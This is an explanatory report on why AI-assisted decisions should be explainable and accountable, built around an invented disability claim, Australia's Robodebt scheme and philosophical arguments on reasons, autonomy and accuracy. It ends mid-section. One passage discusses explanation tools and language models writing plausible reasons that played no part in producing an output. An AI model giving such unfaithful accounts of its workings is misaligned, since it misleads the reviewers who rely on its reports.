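# Explainability and accountability in AI-assisted decisions: why the ability to give reasons matters for human review

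## What is the difference between an accurate, an explainable and an accountable decision?

Lawmakers, philosophers and computer scientists demand that the decisions people make with the help of artificial intelligence (AI) be explainable and accountable. The AI system takes in data about a case, such as a loan application or an X-ray, and returns a prediction, score or recommendation, which somebody then acts on. Many of these systems learned their task from large collections of past examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Often nobody, including the developers and the people who rely on the system or review its results, can trace how a given input led to a given output. Such a system is usually called opaque.

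The subject is difficult because opaque systems can be very good at their task. If a system is nearly always right, it is not obvious why anyone should mind that it gives no reasons. Much of the confusion comes from conflating accuracy, explainability and accountability, which a decision can have or lack separately. A decision is accountable if somebody has to answer for it.

### A refused claim

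In an invented but ordinary case, Ruth Dale, a former warehouse worker with a back injury, applies for a disability benefit. The agency feeds her form, medical records and work history into a model trained on several years of old claims, and the model recommends refusing the claim. In tests, the model has been right 95% of the time. Under the agency's rules, an official must review every refusal before it takes effect. The official, Alan Marsh, can see Dale's file and the recommendation, but not how the model got from one to the other. He can confirm the refusal or overturn it.

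Accuracy is the share of a system's outputs that are correct, measured over many cases. To measure it, the agency needs reference answers, such as the decisions of senior assessors who studied a sample of old files in full. At 95% accuracy, the model gets about 500 of 10,000 claims wrong, but Marsh cannot tell from that figure whether Dale's claim is one of them, or even how often a recommended refusal is wrong. If the model recommended refusing 2,000 of the 10,000 claims, and 400 of the 500 mistakes were among those, one in five of the recommended refusals would be wrong while overall accuracy stayed at 95%.

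An explanation is an account of why a particular output or decision came about. In *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017) distinguish this from a description of how a system works in general, just as someone can explain how to bake a cake without mentioning any particular cake. They argue that an explanation should let an observer work out how far a given input influenced the result, and so should answer at least one of these questions: what the main factors were, whether changing some factor would have changed the outcome, and why two similar cases came out differently. Dale might learn that a gap in her treatment record weighed most, or that a specialist's letter would have changed the result. A system is explainable if people can give such accounts in a form useful to those who need them, and an account that satisfies a statistician may be useless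 to Dale.

A justification is an account of why a decision was right, or at least permitted. It may have nothing to do with what caused the decision. Marsh could write a sound justification of the refusal by comparing Dale's medical evidence with the statute, without learning anything about the model.

Accountability is a relation between people or institutions. The most useful account of it for this report is in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) by Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration. Bovens thought the word had become "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a narrow meaning. An actor, either an official or an organisation, has a formal or informal obligation to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, which may be a superior, a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. The actor first tells the forum what it did. The forum can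 then ask whether the information is adequate and whether the conduct was legitimate, and it may pass judgement. Finally, the actor may face consequences, which range from a fine to a minister's resignation or a ruined reputation.

Bovens treats the possibility of consequences as part of accountability, though some scholars would leave it out. Without that possibility, he argues, an actor is only providing information and has committed itself to nothing. The forum need not actually punish anyone. He avoids the word "sanctions" because many ombudsmen obtain redress without any formal power to impose sanctions, and because the consequences may come from elsewhere, as when an audit office exposes waste and parliament then puts pressure on the minister. He also denies that transparency amounts to accountability. The benefit agency could publish all of its model's code and still not be accountable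 to anyone, because no particular forum would have to examine it.

In Dale's case the actor is the agency, with Marsh acting for it. The model cannot be the actor because it has no conduct to defend and nothing to lose. Müller (2025) similarly argues in *Deep opacity in AI* that the field of explainable AI aims, for now, to let the humans who use a system explain the decisions they based on it, since a machine that answered for its own reasoning would need far more moral autonomy than anyone attributes to it. Marsh has both roles in Bovens's relation. He is a forum for the unit that ran the model, and he is an actor when Dale appeals and a tribunal asks him why he confirmed the refusal.

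### Three things that "reason" can mean

If Dale asks for the reason for the refusal, she could be asking for three different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* illustrates the differences with a tax on sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity is a reason in favour of it, which philosophers call a normative reason. The government may have acted for that reason, but it may also have wanted to help a producer of low-sugar drinks in which some ministers had invested. Its motivating reason, meaning the reason it acted on, would then not be, or not only be, that the tax will reduce obesity.

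A fact can also explain an action without justifying it or being the person's own reason for acting. Othello kills Desdemona because he believes that she has been unfaithful. The fact that he believes this explains the killing, but his own reason for killing her is the supposed infidelity. Since she was faithful, nothing justifies what he does.

The same distinctions apply to Dale's refusal. The normative reasons are the facts in her file that count for refusal under the benefit rules, such as a doctor's finding that she can do seated work for a full day. Marsh's motivating reason could be that finding, or it could be that the model is usually right and he has forty files to clear by Friday. The causes of the model's output are the inputs and the learned numbers that turned them into a recommendation. These need not match anything in the benefit rules or Marsh's reasoning.

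People disagree about how much each of these matters. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) argues that people like Dale should have a right to a justification, and that a right to an explanation is a distraction. Its model is the American appeal court. An appeal judge examines the reasons in the trial judge's written opinion and asks whether they are sound. The appeal judge does not try to find out what really moved the trial judge, who may, as a former prosecutor, be too friendly to the police. If courts can review opaque human decisions this way, Babic and colleagues think, officials can treat opaque AI decisions the same way and look for good normative reasons, which they can actually supply.

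This argument is persuasive up to a point. They acknowledge in a footnote that evidence that the trial judge took a bribe would be relevant, and the exception extends beyond bribery. If Dale suspects that the agency refused her because of her ethnicity, her complaint is about what caused the decision, and a sound justification written afterwards does not answer that complaint.

### Robodebt

A simple and well-understood rule does not necessarily make it easy to hold someone to account, as Australia's Robodebt scheme shows. From 2015, the government used the scheme to recover welfare benefits that it believed it had overpaid. The scheme used only arithmetic, with no learned model.

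Royal commissioner Catherine Holmes describes the method in her *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), whose overview the Tasmanian Times reprinted. The Department of Human Services compared the pay that employers had reported to the tax office with what each recipient had declared, and told the recipient to go online and explain any gap. If the recipient did not explain it satisfactorily, the system divided the employer's figure evenly over the fortnights of the period. In any fortnight where this average was more than the recipient could earn before losing benefit, the system counted an overpayment and raised a debt. The original plan covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years.

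A made-up example shows the flaw. A student earns 1,000 dollars a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then stops work and lives on benefit for the other 13, truthfully reporting no income. Averaging spreads her 13,000 dollars over the year at 500 dollars a fortnight. She then appears to have concealed 500 dollars in every fortnight she didn't work, and to owe money if that is above the limit. But the law based her entitlement on what she actually earned in each fortnight. An expert who reported to the royal commission, writing for Austaxpolicy, points out that the assumption of steady earnings was especially likely to be wrong for students, because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide. A Senate committee, in *Accountability and justice*, put the total at an estimated 1.73 billion dollars in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people.

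The averaging rule was wrong, but it was simple enough for anyone to explain with pencil and paper. Explainability is a property of a system, though, and the people in charge still have to choose to explain it. Recipients who went online and confirmed an employer's annual figure got no warning that the system would average it and bill them. The proposal that went to Cabinet left out averaging, although lawyers at the Department of Social Services had warned in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation.

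The rule was easy to understand, but that did not make anyone answer for it. Public criticism was heavy by the end of 2016, yet the government persisted until November 2019, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by the financial regulator APRA. Community Legal Centres Australia recalls numerous tribunal decisions that struck down averaging in individual cases while the scheme went on, in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The scheme ended only after the Federal Court had found it unlawful in late 2019, as the Prime Minister of Australia noted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

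Bovens's stages help to locate the failure. The forums included a tribunal, an ombudsman and an information commissioner, but Holmes found that none of them was a real hindrance. The tribunal's judgements applied only to the debt in front of it. The ombudsman could ask questions but did not get straight answers. Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) has since concluded, in its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, that one official intentionally misled the ombudsman's investigation in 2017, and that another misled colleagues who were preparing the proposal for Cabinet in 2015.

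The consequences for individuals were late and limited. *Two former federal departmental heads breached public service code 25 times* (The Conversation, 2024) reports that in September 2024 an official inquiry found 97 breaches of the public service code by twelve current and former officials. The two former department heads among them faced no penalty because they had already left. NACC at first declined to investigate the six people the royal commission had referred to it because, according to *NACC won't investigate robodebt referrals* (The Canberra Times, 2024), it was unlikely to obtain significant new evidence. It later reversed that decision and published its findings in March 2026 (NACC, 2026), more than eleven years after the lawyers' warning. It found serious corrupt conduct by two of the six but referred neither for prosecution, for lack of admissible evidence.

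There can also be accountability without explanation. Under American product liability law, as Doshi-Velez and colleagues describe it, a person injured by a badly designed product can recover damages without the court asking how the maker arrived at the design. The maker would have to pay even if nobody understood how the product worked, which is the case for some medicines in everyday use. This gives injured people much more accountability than recipients of Robodebt notices had for four years, but it is only part of what Bovens means by the term, because the maker faces consequences without having to justify the design.

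A system can also be accurate without being explainable or accountable. The model would still be right 95% of the time if Dale's letter read "the system has decided", nobody at the agency could add to it, and she had no right of appeal.

### Four ways of being without reasons

People say that a system "cannot give reasons" in at least four situations, and what helps in one may be useless in another.

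Sometimes somebody knows the reasons for a decision and keeps them secret, which Müller calls shallow opacity. His example is a bank that tells a customer only what the system decided, although the bank could find out why. The developer may claim a trade secret, or the institution may prefer not to argue. Because the obstacle is a choice by whoever holds the information, a law or a court order can remove it.

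In other cases there is nothing to disclose that anyone could use. A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections between them until the outputs fit the examples. The agency could print out every connection strength for Marsh, and its own engineers still couldn't work out from them why Dale's file led to a refusal. Müller calls this standard or black-box opacity. He reserves "deep opacity" for cases in which even the experts cannot possibly find out, whatever efforts they made when building the system. Ordering the agency to disclose a computation too large to follow achieves little, but research might help, as might a simpler model if one exists that does the job as well.

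Now suppose that the research succeeds and an engineer can explain the whole computation to Marsh. The recommendation depended on the spacing of Dale's appointments, the code of her clinic and the number of pages in her file, all of which happened to correlate with refusal in the old claims. Marsh still has no reason to refuse her, because none of these facts counts in favour of refusal. Doshi-Velez and colleagues give a similar example of a surgeon who consults the phase of the moon before agreeing to operate. This is why Müller insists that someone who asks "why?" about a rejected application wants more than causes. More transparency cannot help when the computation contains nothing that resembles a reason, so the agency has to find its own grounds in the file or drop the recommendation. A model that learned from carefully decided claims may instead respond to just those facts that the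 statute makes relevant, but nobody can tell which kind of model they have without examining it.

Dale may also be given plausible reasons that played no part in producing the output. Her letter might cite the doctor's finding about seated work when the recommendation actually depended on the code of her clinic. An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually produced the output, and this one does not. Babic and colleagues make this criticism of a popular family of software tools that build a simple stand-in for an opaque model after the fact and present the stand-in's workings as the explanation. They call the results rationalisations. The same worry applies to language models, which can write out reasons for anything. This is probably the worst position for Marsh. When reasons are secret or lost in the computation, he at least knows that something is missing, but a plausible paragraph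 gives him no cause to look further. He can still treat the paragraph as a proposed justification and check it against the medical file, but he cannot take it as evidence of how the model works.

### Who reviews, and when

A reviewer is someone who checks a decision and can change it. What they need depends a good deal on when they check it.

Marsh checks the refusal before it takes effect, so he is the only one who can spare Dale the loss altogether, but he also has the least time. Bovens treats accountability as something that happens after the conduct in question, so a check like this is closer to taking part in the decision than to holding anyone to account for it. Bovens admits that the line is blurred. He counts a forum's power to block or amend a decision among the possible consequences, and he regards prevention and anticipation as part of what accountability is for. For example,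 an official who expects a tribunal to question a decision may well read the file more carefully before making it.

On appeal, Dale contests the decision before a tribunal that is new to the case. She can dispute the facts, the reasoning or the rule that the agency applied, but only if she can find out what they were. How much the tribunal can correct depends on its powers. Babic and colleagues describe American federal appeal courts as typically accepting the facts as the trial court found them and looking for legal errors. A tribunal that works this way depends on the record of the first decision. If Marsh wrote only "model recommends refusal, confirmed", the tribunal has very little to examine.

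An auditor, an ombudsman or a commission of inquiry arrives later still and can look at thousands of files together. This can reveal errors that are invisible in any one file, such as a high rate of mistakes among refusals or a clinic whose patients fail far more often than others. Here, good records of inputs, outputs and outcomes may be more useful than a stated reason in each case. But these bodies can often only make recommendations, and they arrive after the harm is done. Holmes delivered her report in July 2023, more than three and a half years after the department had stopped raising debts on averaged income alone.

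## Why should a decision-maker have to give reasons?

Reasons could help Marsh, the tribunal and a later inquiry. But they take time to write, and the agency does not owe them to anyone just because they are useful. Philosophers and lawyers have argued that the agency does owe reasons, but they start from different premises and reach different conclusions about what it should write and for whom.

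### Planning ahead and putting mistakes right

In 2009 Washington, D.C., tried to improve its schools by introducing IMPACT, a model that rated teachers and helped decide which of them to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers who lost their jobs could not find anyone to tell them why. Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher, asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it could not explain.

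In *The Right to Explanation*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh (2021) argues that people have a right to an explanation. Following the moral philosopher T. M. Scanlon, she treats a right as a limit on decision-makers' discretion. Anyone who proposes a new right therefore has to show that it protects an important and widespread interest from a real threat, does so better than the alternatives would, and imposes burdens that nobody could reasonably object to.

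She is concerned with people's interest in "informed self-advocacy", a set of abilities they need when others make and apply the rules they live under. They need to be able to present their interests and values to the rule-makers, make plans, and get wrong decisions corrected. For example, someone might plan by spending years on a degree because a job requires it. Planning depends partly on correction, because preparing for years is rational only if you can be fairly confident of fixing a mistake that would wreck the plan.

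Vredenburgh thinks this interest becomes weighty in institutions that people cannot realistically avoid, where a few officials hold the authority but knowledge of the rules is scattered among many offices. Her example is Kafka's *The Trial*, in which the authorities arrest and execute Josef K. without telling him the charge. He does not know what rule he is supposed to have broken, so he could not have obeyed it and cannot defend himself. Her argument applies to any opaque bureaucracy, with or without computers. Jongepier and Keymolen, in *Explanation and agency*, also deny that the right depends on a machine having made the decision. They derive it from the effect that a decision has on someone's ability to form and act on her own reasons.

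Vredenburgh wants explanations of the rules behind decisions, not reconstructions of how particular decisions came about. To plan, Dale needs to know the rule and what people generally have to do to satisfy it, which Vredenburgh calls a rule-based causal explanation. To object to a decision or comment on a proposed rule, Dale needs to know the rule and the main reasons for having it or for applying it to her, which Vredenburgh calls a rule-based normative explanation.

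Vredenburgh thinks that someone who is not an expert can't tell that a factor in a hiring decision is objectionable without knowing why the employer thinks it matters. Kyle Behm, who had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, applied for several low-skilled service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them, although he was qualified. The applications included personality tests, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. No employer had explained anything, but that one fact was enough for his father, a retired lawyer, to file a discrimination complaint with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the American federal agency for such cases. Vredenburgh thinks that most people in Behm's position, without a lawyer's expertise, would not have complained.

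Vredenburgh's argument also has to account for how much work explanations require. A general account of the rules takes little work to produce but may be no use to Dale, while an account tailored to each claimant would require the agency to document every detail. She chooses the general account and adds free experts to help people use it. When Indiana automated part of its welfare system, claimants received notices of "failure to cooperate" and, as a state senator complained, no longer had a caseworker to call about a missing signature or document. An adviser who sees many such notices can also spot patterns that no single claimant could.

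To give a general account of how a learned model decides, Vredenburgh relies on simple stand-in models, tested against the opaque model's outputs. She describes explanations of algorithms as "both possible and cheap". Relying on stand-ins is probably the weakest step in her argument, because a stand-in can pass that test and still be what Babic and colleagues call a rationalisation. Vredenburgh concedes that a simplified model may give people only an illusion of understanding, and that some processes may be too complex for anything better.

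Her answer for those cases depends on what is at stake. When the stakes are high and an institution allocates harms or entitlements, the right rules out an opaque procedure that gives people no chance to learn how to comply. When people compete for benefits, a rougher explanation may be enough, because fairness then requires only that the competitors be equally well placed to understand the criteria. Dale is claiming an entitlement, so on this test the agency could not let the model settle her claim unless she could still find out what she had to show.

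### Autonomy

In *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, Vaassen (2022) bases his whole argument on planning. He defines a system as opaque to a person to the extent that she is not in a position to grasp what causes its outcomes. On the account he uses, a factor causes an outcome if the outcome or its probability changes when we change that factor and hold the other causes fixed. If better references would have got an applicant the job, his poor references explain the rejection, even if the code contains nothing about references.

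This definition implies that people who face an opaque system do not know how to influence it. People study for the right degree or drive carefully partly to affect decisions that will shape their lives, and they can't do so effectively if they don't know which factors count. Vaassen imagines that all applications for government jobs go through GOV-1, a system that needs only an accurately completed questionnaire and is the most reliable selector available. He grants that such a system could also be fair, that people could trust it, and that they could ask for a second check of its results. Someone who wanted a government career would still not know how to prepare for one. Unlike many complaints about opaque systems, this one applies even when the system is accurate and fair.

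An institution owes the people its decisions affect a causal explanation, and owes it early. Vaassen points out that causal explanations can be hypothetical. For example, an adviser may tell a student that she would not get the job if she applied this year, because she has not finished her degree. An explanation that arrives with the rejection letter comes too late to give much of this guidance.

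Taylor (2023) notes in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* that information can support people's autonomy even when they cannot change the result. An explanation could therefore help Dale, even though she could not have planned her back injury. A person who learns that an insurer refused a request because of a pre-existing condition can look for another insurer, or vote for a different health system.

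A more serious difficulty is that a true causal explanation can be bad advice. If the number of pages in Dale's file affects the model's output, a true explanation implies that she should have sent more pages. Vredenburgh tries to avoid this by asking for the causes of the outcome a rule is meant to track, such as repaying a loan, rather than the causes of the model's output. That encourages people to acquire the relevant quality rather than a proxy for it. But a person who follows that advice can still get an unfavorable decision, because the model may be responding to the proxy. When the model doesn't follow the rule, neither explanation is enough alone, and the real fault is that the agency is using the model.

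In *Beyond Transparency*, the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk argues that even correct advice can be dangerous when it comes without reasons. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different result. This helps a person get what she wants, but she has to accept it on authority, because it doesn't show her the reasons for the decision or whether the procedure is reliable. Often several different changes would work, and whoever designs the method decides which ones she hears about. Pamuk imagines a child-protection agency that uses a risk model to tell parents what to do to keep their child. They might be told to arrive on time for appointments, stop drinking or move house. They would have little choice but to obey, even if they saw no connection between the change and their child's safety. By complying, they would also make the model more accurate and so harder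 to reform. Caseworkers can have this power too, but parents can argue with them.

### What those in power owe the public

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, an early draft, Lazar argues that computational systems give power to the people who use them, and that new or newly intense relations of power are generally permissible only if those who hold the power have proper authority and exercise it through legitimate procedures. Reasonably competent members of the community must be able to determine whether these conditions are met. Lazar calls this requirement publicity and regards it as part of what makes power legitimate. The public cannot make this judgment unless the powerful can explain how they decide, including what their computers contribute, so those who govern with opaque systems owe an explanation.

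In the later version, *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), Lazar argues that decision subjects are entitled to an explanation because the system limits their freedom. But the duty is owed primarily to the wider political community, whose equality is at stake and whose authorisation makes the exercise of power permissible. If the agency were refusing claims without proper authority, people who have never claimed a benefit would also have grounds for complaint. The duty is therefore less to explain every decision than to be able to explain decisions in general, or to give citizens the materials to construct an explanation.

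This duty is still demanding. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) summarises it as requiring institutions to reveal their decision rules and show that their training data are appropriate evidence, that their process is robust, and that they can make the right decisions for the right reasons. An accuracy figure does not establish the last of these. The duty also covers private companies when they govern people, for example by policing what users do online.

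Political philosophers have also asked which reasons should count. John Rawls did most to develop the idea of public reason, which holds that the state should justify its use of power by considerations that all reasonable citizens could accept, whatever their religion or view of life. *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (Binns, 2018) applies this idea to the justifications that institutions give for the outputs of automated systems. *AI, Explainability and Public Reason* (Maclure, 2021) uses it to argue that organisations should be legally required to be able to explain and justify automated decisions that affect people's rights, wellbeing or opportunities. The paper rejects the objection that human minds are opaque too. *Artificial intelligence and democratic legitimacy* (Jebari and Hultin Rosenberg, 2022) argues that efficiency and accuracy are not enough to make public authorities'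 use of such systems legitimate.

Public reason mainly restricts what the agency can offer as a reason. The spacing of Dale's medical appointments may indeed correlate with past refusals, but the agency would still have to defend the relevance of that correlation to citizens who see no connection between appointments and an inability to work. Vredenburgh requires only the rule and some information about why it is appropriate, not reasons that every reasonable citizen should find sufficient.

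Pamuk gives a recent example of power without a public explanation. In March 2025 the US State Department announced "Catch and Revoke", a policy under which an AI tool reviews foreign students' social media accounts for signs of support for terrorist groups. The government reportedly revoked 1,400 visas in the first month and a half. It did not show the students any evidence or explain how it was using AI in the decisions. Pamuk thinks that publishing the phrases the algorithm weighs heavily would not be enough. She thinks the public needs a justification of the whole system that ordinary people can understand and that uses politically chosen standards to defend how the system distributes benefits and burdens. She also doubts that full technical disclosure would help, because it would mostly empower AI experts from private companies.

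This seems right about the policy, but if the tool has confused a student with someone else, she needs to know which post it flagged, and she can't learn that from a justification of the system.

### What reasons do in law

Legal systems required decision-makers to give reasons long before algorithms became a concern. *The Case Against Explainability* (Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach, 2023) identifies four purposes of this requirement.

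Requiring officials to write down their reasons can improve their decisions, even if nobody ever reads the reasons. Officials work more slowly and carefully, and they feel pressure to reach a decision they can defend. Giving reasons also serves due process. Reasons help the person subject to the decision prepare an objection, let both sides estimate the chances of an appeal, and leave a record for a court to examine.

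Giving reasons also respects human agency, because it treats the decision subject as someone who can understand and criticise what the authorities do to her. Even where no further appeal is possible, a supreme court's reasons give the losing side something to criticise in public. The decision-maker, too, acts as a rational agent by having reasons. The last purpose of giving reasons is to strengthen authority, since people find a reasoned decision easier to accept and can use it as guidance for later cases. Reasons also help hold officials accountable, because officials care about their reputation and about what a later review may find.

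In *Lost in Translation*, Wasserman Rozen, Gilad-Bachrach and Elkin-Koren (2023) sort these purposes by who benefits. Due process and respect serve the decision subject, better decisions serve the decision-maker, and authority serves the system as a whole. The law does not require everyone to give reasons. Jurors give none, and Wasserman Rozen and colleagues suggest that deliberating with each other restrains them instead.

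They conclude that software-generated explanations fail at the first three purposes but do very well at the fourth. A model does not worry about embarrassment or reversal on appeal, so having to explain its decisions does not make it more careful. It is also unclear whether a machine-generated text respects anyone's agency or is what lawyers mean by an explanation. Such a text can still persuade people to accept the decision. They consider this dangerous because the public would then trust the system based on explanations that had done nothing to make it trustworthy.

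Their argument works best where a machine has replaced the official. The agency still employs Marsh, and all the old pressures apply to him if he has to write his own reasons for refusing Dale, but they mostly don't if he can paste in a paragraph the software produced. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion by a different argument. It advises against uses of AI that largely replace decision-making and leave people to check the outputs, but it allows opaque systems to support even high-risk decisions in other roles, so long as people can explain the decisions. By that standard, Marsh should be deciding the claim himself, perhaps with some help from the model, rather than confirming or overturning a recommendation.

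### When explanations cost accuracy

The case for self-advocacy assumes that an institution can state its criteria without making worse decisions. Cordasco and Véliz (2026, *Journal of Business Ethics*) argue that this is not always possible. An explanation that helps people advocate for themselves must be reliable, so that it tracks the truth, and verifiable, so that others can check it independently. They argue that both qualities conflict with accuracy in open-ended settings, where decision-makers have to discover the right criteria rather than stipulate them in advance.

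A panel choosing a theatre's artistic director may not know what it wants until it has met the candidates, and one of them may convince it that the theatre needs something the advertisement did not mention. If the panel had to give every unsuccessful candidate a true and checkable explanation, the safe course would be to fix the criteria beforehand and score everyone against them, but it might then appoint the wrong person.

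Cordasco and Véliz find this trade-off in human decisions and a structural counterpart in AI systems. Because requiring what they call thick explanations would systematically make decisions worse, they conclude that the interest in self-advocacy cannot by itself support a general right to them. In their view, institutions may still owe thick explanations in some cases, on grounds of legality, fairness and trust.

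Vredenburgh's article, published five years earlier, contains part of an answer to Cordasco and Véliz. She asks for high-level rules, which may be less detailed than the explanations they criticise, and she takes no position on how many labour-market decisions fall under the right. But if the panel has yet to discover its criteria, it has no rule to publish when candidates need to plan. In such cases, the right she defends either gives people very little or imposes the burden that Cordasco and Véliz describe.

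Their objection is much weaker in Dale's case, because a statute sets the eligibility criteria for her benefit and the agency isn't free to discover better ones. Officials still need judgement to decide whether someone can do seated work for a full day, but legality alone requires the agency to show that it applied the statute. A general right to an explanation may still be the wrong thing to aim for. Karlan and Kugelberg's *No right to an explanation* (2025), as their research group MINT summarises it, treats such a right as often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted, while accepting that explanations sometimes serve important purposes.

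### Does the system have any reasons to give?

Taylor accepts most of the motives for wanting explanations. People want to check that a decision was fair, protect their own plans, and judge whether a system is harming society. But she doubts whether an automated system can give them what they need to do so.

Identifying a factor that made a difference to a decision is often not enough. In one of Taylor's examples, a bank refuses a mortgage and tells the applicant that her lack of a long loan history counted against her. She may reasonably want to know why it counted. A loan history may show that someone borrows responsibly, or it may merely be common among affluent people, in which case using it is arguably less fair and could entrench inequality. Taylor thinks that asking an automated system for its reasons makes no more sense than asking a cloud why it rained on you.

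Taylor has two other objections. First, with complex systems, it may not be possible to identify even the factors that made a difference, and an explanation that exists only in principle does not help, because the point was to give people something they could use. Second, if institutions could provide everything that the motives for a right to an explanation call for, they would face far more scrutiny than actuaries or bank managers ever did. Taylor does not regard this as a refutation, but it means that the case for the right has to be very strong. She proposes to evaluate automated decisions by their outcomes. If a system consistently favours the rich, that is reason enough to act, regardless of how it reached its decisions.

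The obvious reply to Taylor's objection is to ask the bank for its reasons. Taylor anticipates this and answers that companies usually hide their reasons too, but a law can forbid that secrecy. The harder case is when nobody at the bank decided that loan history should count, because the model learned to use it from old data. The bank then has no original reason to disclose, but it can still justify continuing to use the factor, or stop using it if it can't. Vredenburgh's normative explanation requires no more than this. Taylor's objection therefore defeats a right to the system's own reasons, but not a right to the institution's justification.

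On the burden of giving reasons, Vredenburgh points to duties institutions already have. American lenders must give the principal reasons for refusing credit, and British guidance on workplace discipline calls for clear rules and a record of the reasons for any action. These duties are narrower than what Taylor has in mind, so they show only that institutions can meet a modest requirement.

Taylor admits that it is unclear how well information about outcomes can promote fairness and autonomy. It seems unlikely to do much for autonomy. A high error rate among refusals is a good reason for the agency to withdraw the model, but Dale can't use it to work out what evidence to send.

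### One decision or the whole system

Much of the information these arguments require is about the system rather than Dale. To satisfy Lazar and Pamuk, the agency would have to publish its rules, defend its training data and the factors it uses, and show who bears the errors. People who want to plan also need general information, before they apply.

Unfairness between groups is also easier to see across many decisions than in a single one. Vredenburgh describes how American discrimination law relies on statistical patterns, because one biased decision can seem reasonable. As a rule of thumb, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission checks whether a group's selection rate is below about 80% of the most successful group's. If an employer hires 30% of the men who apply and 20% of the women, the women's rate is two-thirds of the men's, and the employer has to justify its procedure. Here, Taylor's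 outcomes show that an explanation of Vredenburgh's kind is due.

Vredenburgh argues, citing Robodebt, that general information is often enough to correct individual mistakes too. Once campaigners had publicised the averaging method, recipients could challenge their debts without learning how the system had handled their own cases. But they could check the sums against their payslips, whereas Dale cannot run the model herself. From a general description of a learned model, she may learn that treatment history matters without finding out that the agency has mixed up her records with another patient's. The Robodebt recipients also needed somewhere to take their complaints because, as Vredenburgh herself says, an explanation cannot overturn a decision without an appeals process.

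For a mistake like that, Dale and the tribunal need to know why her own claim was refused. Due process, respect for her agency, and the hope that writing reasons will make Marsh more careful are also grounds for giving reasons. But if Marsh decided the claim himself, none of these requires anyone to trace the model's computation. He can name the facts he relied on and the provision he applied, and Dale can dispute both. She does need to know what produced the model's output if she suspects discrimination, or if Marsh refused the claim only because the model recommended it. In the second case, if nobody can explain the output, Marsh has no reasons of his own to offer.

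## Can high accuracy take the place of reasons?

Marsh might say his reason for refusing Dale is that the model recommended it and the model is nearly always right. People often accept reasons like this. Pilots trust altimeters and patients trust blood tests, often without being able to explain how they work. Several philosophers, many of them writing about medicine, think an opaque system should be judged mainly on its well-tested accuracy, and that requiring reasons as well can hurt the people the requirement is meant to protect.

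### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex London made a well-known case for this view in 2019. According to the philosopher Stefan Buijsman in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, London thinks it is wrong to put explainability ahead of accuracy in fields where we know little about the underlying causes, because patients then suffer from missed diagnoses and needless tests.

London argues against a view of expertise, dating back to ancient Greece, in which an expert knows both what to do and why it works. Structural engineers fit this view because they can calculate how a bridge will behave under load and use the calculations to explain their design. Doctors often can't explain their choices this way. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and no one is yet sure why lithium stabilises mood. Doctors are right to prescribe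 such drugs because there is evidence, ideally from randomised trials, that patients who take them do better.

Sometimes an explanation does more harm than having none. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as they could, on the theory that this would make the cancer less likely to return. The theory was plausible and easy to explain to patients, but it took a series of clinical trials to show that it was false. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because these people were developing more cancer than the control group and dying at a higher rate.

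The same reasoning applies to a choice between two models. Suppose the benefit agency could replace its opaque model with one that Marsh can follow but that is three percentage points less accurate. Out of 10,000 claims, the new model would get 800 wrong instead of 500. Buijsman points out that studies have not found a clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability, but where there is one, anyone who prefers the model Marsh can follow has to say why its explanations are worth 300 more mistakes.

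London wants more evidence than one good test result. He wants regulators to treat a medical AI system rather like a drug and approve it only for the specific tasks it has been tested on. He thinks developers should test it on data from varied settings and compare it with current care in prospective trials that measure patient outcomes. Hospitals should then keep checking it as conditions change.

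Rich Caruana and colleagues reported a case that tests this view. In their work on predicting which pneumonia patients would die, a neural network rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but hospitals had been sending asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which helped more of them survive. Caruana and colleagues preferred a less accurate model that let them see and correct the weight it gave to asthma. London instead argues that the network was right about who dies under standard care, and that doctors might have used it to find patients who needed more than that. In London's view, nobody should have used it to predict who would die without treatment, because it could not do that.

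He is right about what the network could do, but his view relies heavily on somebody noticing the difference. Further tests on hospital records would not have revealed it, because the asthmatic patients in those records survived too. A trial in which doctors used the network to decide whom to admit might have revealed it by harming some of the patients. Looking at the weight on asthma revealed it before anyone was hurt.

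London's argument is also weaker for benefit offices than for hospitals. Whether a patient has a tumour doesn't depend on the radiologist's opinion, and a biopsy can show whether that opinion was right. The agency, however, measured its model against the decisions of senior assessors. Those decisions are correct only if the assessors applied the statute properly, and checking that means examining their reasons. So the accuracy figure already depends on the assessors' reasons. Buijsman adds that accuracy can be hard to determine in social settings, because acting on an output often changes the situation. If the agency refuses Dale and she takes a job that damages her back because she has no other income, its records will show that she was able to work.

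### What makes a process reliable

In the theory of knowledge, reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer can explain that process. For example, you are justified in believing that the woman across the street is your sister, even if you can't say how you recognise her face. Durán and Jongsma's *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021) applies this idea to medical AI under the name computational reliabilism.

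Their example is dose-AI, an imaginary system that calculates chemotherapy doses. If dose-AI is reliable, medical staff are justified in trusting that the dose is right, even though nobody can follow the computation. The formal version of the claim compares two systems that have both done well so far, one because it is reliable and the other by luck. The reliable system's next results are more likely to be trustworthy.

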